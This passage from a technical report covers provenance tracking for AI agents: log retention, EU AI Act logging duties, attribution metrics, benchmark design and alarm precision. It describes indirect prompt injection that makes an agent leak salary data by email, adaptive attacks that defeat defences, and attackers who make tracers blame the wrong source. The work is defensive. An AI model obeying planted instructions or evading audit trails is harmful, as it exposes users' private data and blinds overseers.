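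References, which OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data, are the most useful of the four because an investigator has to request a text only when a comparison or rerun requires it. The system should also record each access to the text. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends recording who opened a log, when, from where and with what level of permission.

Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so AiAuthZ keeps the row and erases only its encrypted content when the retention period ends. The chain remains valid because AiAuthZ calculates each fingerprint from a hash of the content and the decision on the call. An auditor could still confirm that the agent had permission to send an email, but could no longer read the email.

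The retention period has to allow for late discovery. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The agency responsible did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days later, when a log kept for only 30 days would no longer have included the access. A reasonable compromise is to delete sensitive texts earlier than the graph's structure, except for texts connected to high-risk actions or an open investigation. AESIA's guide advises getting authorisation before destroying records involved in legal proceedings.

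### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of software that evaluates employees for promotion. An agent that ranked job candidates would probably also be high-risk, but one that only helped word a letter to a candidate probably would not.

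The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric features such as their faces. It doesn't require a task identifier, a list of the texts in the model's context, or protection against tampering.

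Article 19, as quoted by AESIA, requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, the same duty to keep logs. It also requires them to monitor the system and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. They must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

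None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

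*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. An agent with several tasks is also harder to investigate in practice, because the provider may hold the model's traffic while the deployer holds the tool calls and the mail log. Articles 19 and 26 require each to keep the logs it controls, but Article 12 doesn't require the identifiers that would let an investigator join the two sets of logs.

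## Testing whether the attributions are right

A provenance graph alone doesn't show whether its edges are correct. Some trackers, including AgentLoupe, come without error rates. To measure error rates, a tester needs runs in which the cause of each action is already known.

### Precision and recall of a graph

Let $T$ be the set of true edges in a run, and $E$ the set of edges that the tracker draws. Then

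$$P = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Over-tainting lowers the precision $P$, and under-tainting lowers the recall $R$. The table gives both measures for the running example, which has 13 true edges.

| Method | Edges drawn | True edges found | Precision | Recall | Causes of the email found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By session | 48 | 13 | 27% | 100% | Both |
| By task, email under B | 17 | 12 | 71% | 92% | Page 4 only |
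| By task, email under C | 15 | 12 | 80% | 92% | Salary offer only |
| By task, email under B, with the transfer from C recorded | 18 | 13 | 72% | 100% | Both |
| Perfect on everything except the email | 11 | 11 | 100% | 85% | Neither |

Session-level attribution has perfect recall because it draws every possible edge. Its precision is no better than chance, since picking edges at random from the 48 would also be right 27% of the time on average. Task-level attribution is far more precise and misses only one edge, the one that represents the leak. Filing the email under C hides the attack, even though it scores even better on these two measures.

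The bottom row describes a hypothetical tracker that attributes the three harmless actions perfectly but draws no edges for the email, the only harmful action. Its F1 score is 0.92, compared with 0.80 for task-level attribution with the email under B, even though it gives an investigator no information about the email. Testers should report recall separately for harmful actions, where this tracker scores zero.

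### Deciding which edges are true

The count of 13 true edges leaves out the bank balance because the agent didn't use it. Counting it would raise the total to 14 and the precision of task-level attribution from 71% to 76%, without any change to the tracker.

Wang and colleagues give this kind of disagreement as the reason that nobody has an agreed measure of provenance accuracy. Annotators can also differ on how finely to divide a run, or on whether an observation triggered a step or the agent had already planned it. They suggest three ways to handle this:

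- Accept any graph from a set that fits the run under stated rules.
- Score individual edges, giving less weight to those on which annotators disagree.
- Keep only the edges that a rerun shows to be necessary.

Keeping only necessary edges works for the bank balance example but fails when two pages contain the same instruction, because neither page is necessary by itself. Weighting edges by agreement is less strict, but a tracker's score then means little unless the tester also reports how often the annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues also recommend scoring logged and inferred edges separately. Logged edges are easy to check against the log, so in a combined score, thousands of them would hide errors in the few inferred edges.

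A program can check the graph without annotators by counting contradictions, such as an action that used a file before the agent opened it. Many contradictions show that the graph is unreliable, though a graph without any can still be wrong.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

None of the 25 benchmark entries in Wang and colleagues' catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance, from evidence and tool results through memory to outside effects and repairs. Wang and colleagues gave a benchmark the top rating for a capability only if it released the correct answer for each case and a score computed from those answers. They then sorted the benchmarks into six families and gave each family the rating of its best member, so a family's rating can overstate what its other benchmarks test.

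In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, a family of benchmarks needed labels for at least three of the nine provenance relations to get the top rating in that category, and none did. Citation benchmarks label only whether a source supports a claim, benchmarks for finding failures label the responsible step, and Cai and colleagues' TaintBench labels whether a source influenced a sink. Wang and colleagues built the catalogue by following citations from 15 starting works, and no independent second person checked the ratings. However, the paper on *AgentTrails* (2026), a system that rebuilds dependency graphs from logs, also lists the lack of ground-truth benchmarks for provenance as an open question.

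Two newer benchmarks do label the causes of actions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,396 audit questions about recorded runs, and each question has one correct source. Different questions about the same action can have different answers. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the company's policy explains the choice of tool, while the user's message supplies the booking number. Separate questions would suit the leaked email well, because "who chose the address?" and "where did the salary figures come from?" would each get their own score. The best system named the right source 64.5% of the time, and the strongest general-purpose model did so 60.4% of the time.

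*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels one primary cause in each of more than 1,300 runs and, for some unsafe actions, a chain of contributing steps. In both benchmarks, software helped produce the labels and people checked them. These labels record what a careful reader would conclude from the log, but a rerun might show something different. Neither paper describes runs with interleaved tasks.

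Other benchmarks interleave tasks but don't label what caused each action. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 tasks twice, once without interruption and once interrupted by work on four other unfinished tasks. Across seven agents, the interruptions lowered the success rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The logs show agents confusing the requirements of different tasks, but the benchmark scores only the final code. The test suites by Tian and colleagues and Jaye and colleagues also measure whether agents finish their work, not why they took each action.

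Privacy benchmarks are closer in subject but often test one task at a time. *PiSAs* (2026), which covers agents shared by several users, acknowledges that this misses cases where an agent properly reads information for one task and then reveals it in another. No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to both interleave tasks and label the cause of each action.

### A test with concurrent tasks

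Existing benchmarks already contain most of the parts for such a test. The design below combines them, using the running example as one scenario.

**Planted sources.** The tester puts a distinctive item in each source so that its effects are easy to recognise. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted private strings in one task and found that 2.6% to 4.9% of them, depending on the model, appeared in the output of a later task. They counted only exact copies, so a fuller test also needs to plant facts that the agent has to reword or calculate with, and instructions that change a decision without adding any text to the output.

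The agent may ignore a planted instruction, so the tester has to run the agent with and without it to confirm each effect, and label the run by what the agent did.

A tester can't fairly compare two runs of interleaved tasks if results arrive in a different order each time. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a controller that holds back each sub-agent's result until the main agent has reached a chosen point. For every late result, a hidden list records what the agent must change, leave alone and check again. A provenance test could use the same controller and add the true causes of each action to the list. *Async-RBench*'s scenarios divide a single job among sub-agents, so the tester would have to replace those parts with separate user requests.

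The tests need to include harmless transfers between tasks, because otherwise a tracker that treated every transfer as an attack would get a perfect score. For example, the user might ask the agent to add the winning laptop to the candidate's offer. A correct tracker draws an edge from the laptop report to the offer but raises no alarm. This matters in practice, since *AGATE* (2026), a defence that checks where an action's content came from, had trouble with legitimate reuse and with rewritten arguments.

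The test needs to cover delayed effects, such as when an agent saves a note based on a page it read and uses the note in a new session the next week, or schedules a script that runs after the session ends. It also needs to include notes that the agent retrieves and then ignores, which are common. Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 recorded coding runs with memory systems in *Delivered, Not Used*. They found that most of the retrieved entries were irrelevant, and that agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. In two of the three systems, most retrievals repeated something the agent could already see, so an action that matches a note doesn't show that the agent relied on it.

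**Runs with one task removed.** Chang and colleagues' paired runs keep every request for the main task identical and remove all the other tasks. A provenance test can remove one task at a time. In the running example, the results should look like this:

| Tasks in the run | Payment | Laptop report | Draft reply | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Made | Written | Saved | Sent with the salary offer |
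| B and C | None | Unchanged | Unchanged | Sent with the salary offer |
| A and C | Unchanged | None | Unchanged | Not sent |
| A and B | Unchanged | Unchanged | None | Not sent, or sent without the offer |

The email changes when either B or C is missing, so the tester then removes individual texts from those two tasks. The tester gives the tracker only the run with all three tasks and compares the tracker's edges with the causes found by removal.

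Removing a task also shortens the context and changes the timing, and either change could affect the agent. Replacing the task with an unrelated one of similar length would help rule this out, although the choice of replacement matters. Chang and colleagues found an average drop of 14.9 points when the interrupting tasks concerned a different part of the code and 8.1 points when they concerned the same part. The two groups contained different main tasks, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

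The tester also has to run every version more than once. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a privacy benchmark, ran 936 tasks five times each and found that more tasks leaked in at least one of the five runs than in the first run alone. Running each of the four versions in the table five times would take 20 runs for this one scenario, not counting tests of individual texts.

Finally, the comparison should include trackers that are obviously bad. When Zhao used dependency graphs to predict which runs would fail, a chain linking each step to the previous one did better than the graph recovered from the log on three of six datasets. If a similar chain scored well on a provenance test, the scenarios would be too easy, or the score would measure something other than correct attribution.

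### Attackers who know the tracker

A test with fixed attacks measures how a tracker performs against attackers who have never studied it. Real attackers can try one wording after another until something works. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences, each against attacks designed for it. Against each defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded. This was a higher rate than ordinary attacks achieved against the same agents with no defence.

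Newer defences have not solved the problem. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 defence setups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Attackers who knew the defence succeeded about 92% of the time on average in both groups. Good results against fixed attacks are therefore weak evidence of security, but these rates don't predict how a provenance tracker would do, because most of the defences in the two studies are detectors or warnings in the prompt.

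Systems that check an agent's actions have had less testing of this kind. Some developers have attacked their own systems, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds no standard, independent test that applies the same informed attacker to all of them. It also identifies the first label on each text as a weak spot. If someone persuades the user to paste the text of page 4 into a request, the software labels the hidden instruction as the user's own words, and every later check relies on that wrong label.

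An attacker may also want the investigator to blame the wrong source. For example, the author of page 4 could copy phrases from page 2, so that a text comparison wrongly identifies page 2 as the source. A defence test that records only whether the email went out would miss this. The tester should give the attacker the tracker's rules, its thresholds and a fixed number of attempts, and report precision and recall with and without the attacker.

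### Alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company turns its tracker into an alarm that goes off whenever untrusted text appears to have caused a harmful call. The agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are attacks. The alarm detects 95% of attacks and goes off by mistake on 2% of harmless calls:

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \text{ true alarms}, \qquad 0.02 \times 9{,}990 \approx 200 \text{ false alarms}$$

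Only about one alarm in 22 is real, a precision of 4.5%. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend more than 17 hours to find nine or ten attacks, and they may well start dismissing alarms without reading them.

The same alarm would look excellent on a benchmark. If half of the test cases were attacks, its precision would be 98%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of calls are attacks, the alarm has recall $R$, and it goes off on a share $f$ of harmless calls, then

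$$P = \frac{R\pi}{R\pi + f(1 - \pi)}$$

When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate $f$ matters much more than the recall $R$. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would catch an average of only 0.5 more attacks and leave all 200 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%, or one false alarm per thousand harmless calls.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. The company could run the first alarm, which takes little compute, on every call and rerun the agent only for the 209 or so calls that set it off. If the reruns cleared 95% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real ones, about 10 false and 9 true alarms would remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A harmless transfer between tasks could easily cause a false alarm in both, because the other task's text did influence the call.

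It takes a large test to show that a false-alarm rate is this low. If an alarm doesn't go off on $n$ independent harmless calls, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below roughly $3/n$. A hundred harmless calls without a false alarm are therefore compatible with a rate of 3%, which is higher than the rate in this example. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless calls without a false alarm, and they need to include many legitimate transfers between tasks.
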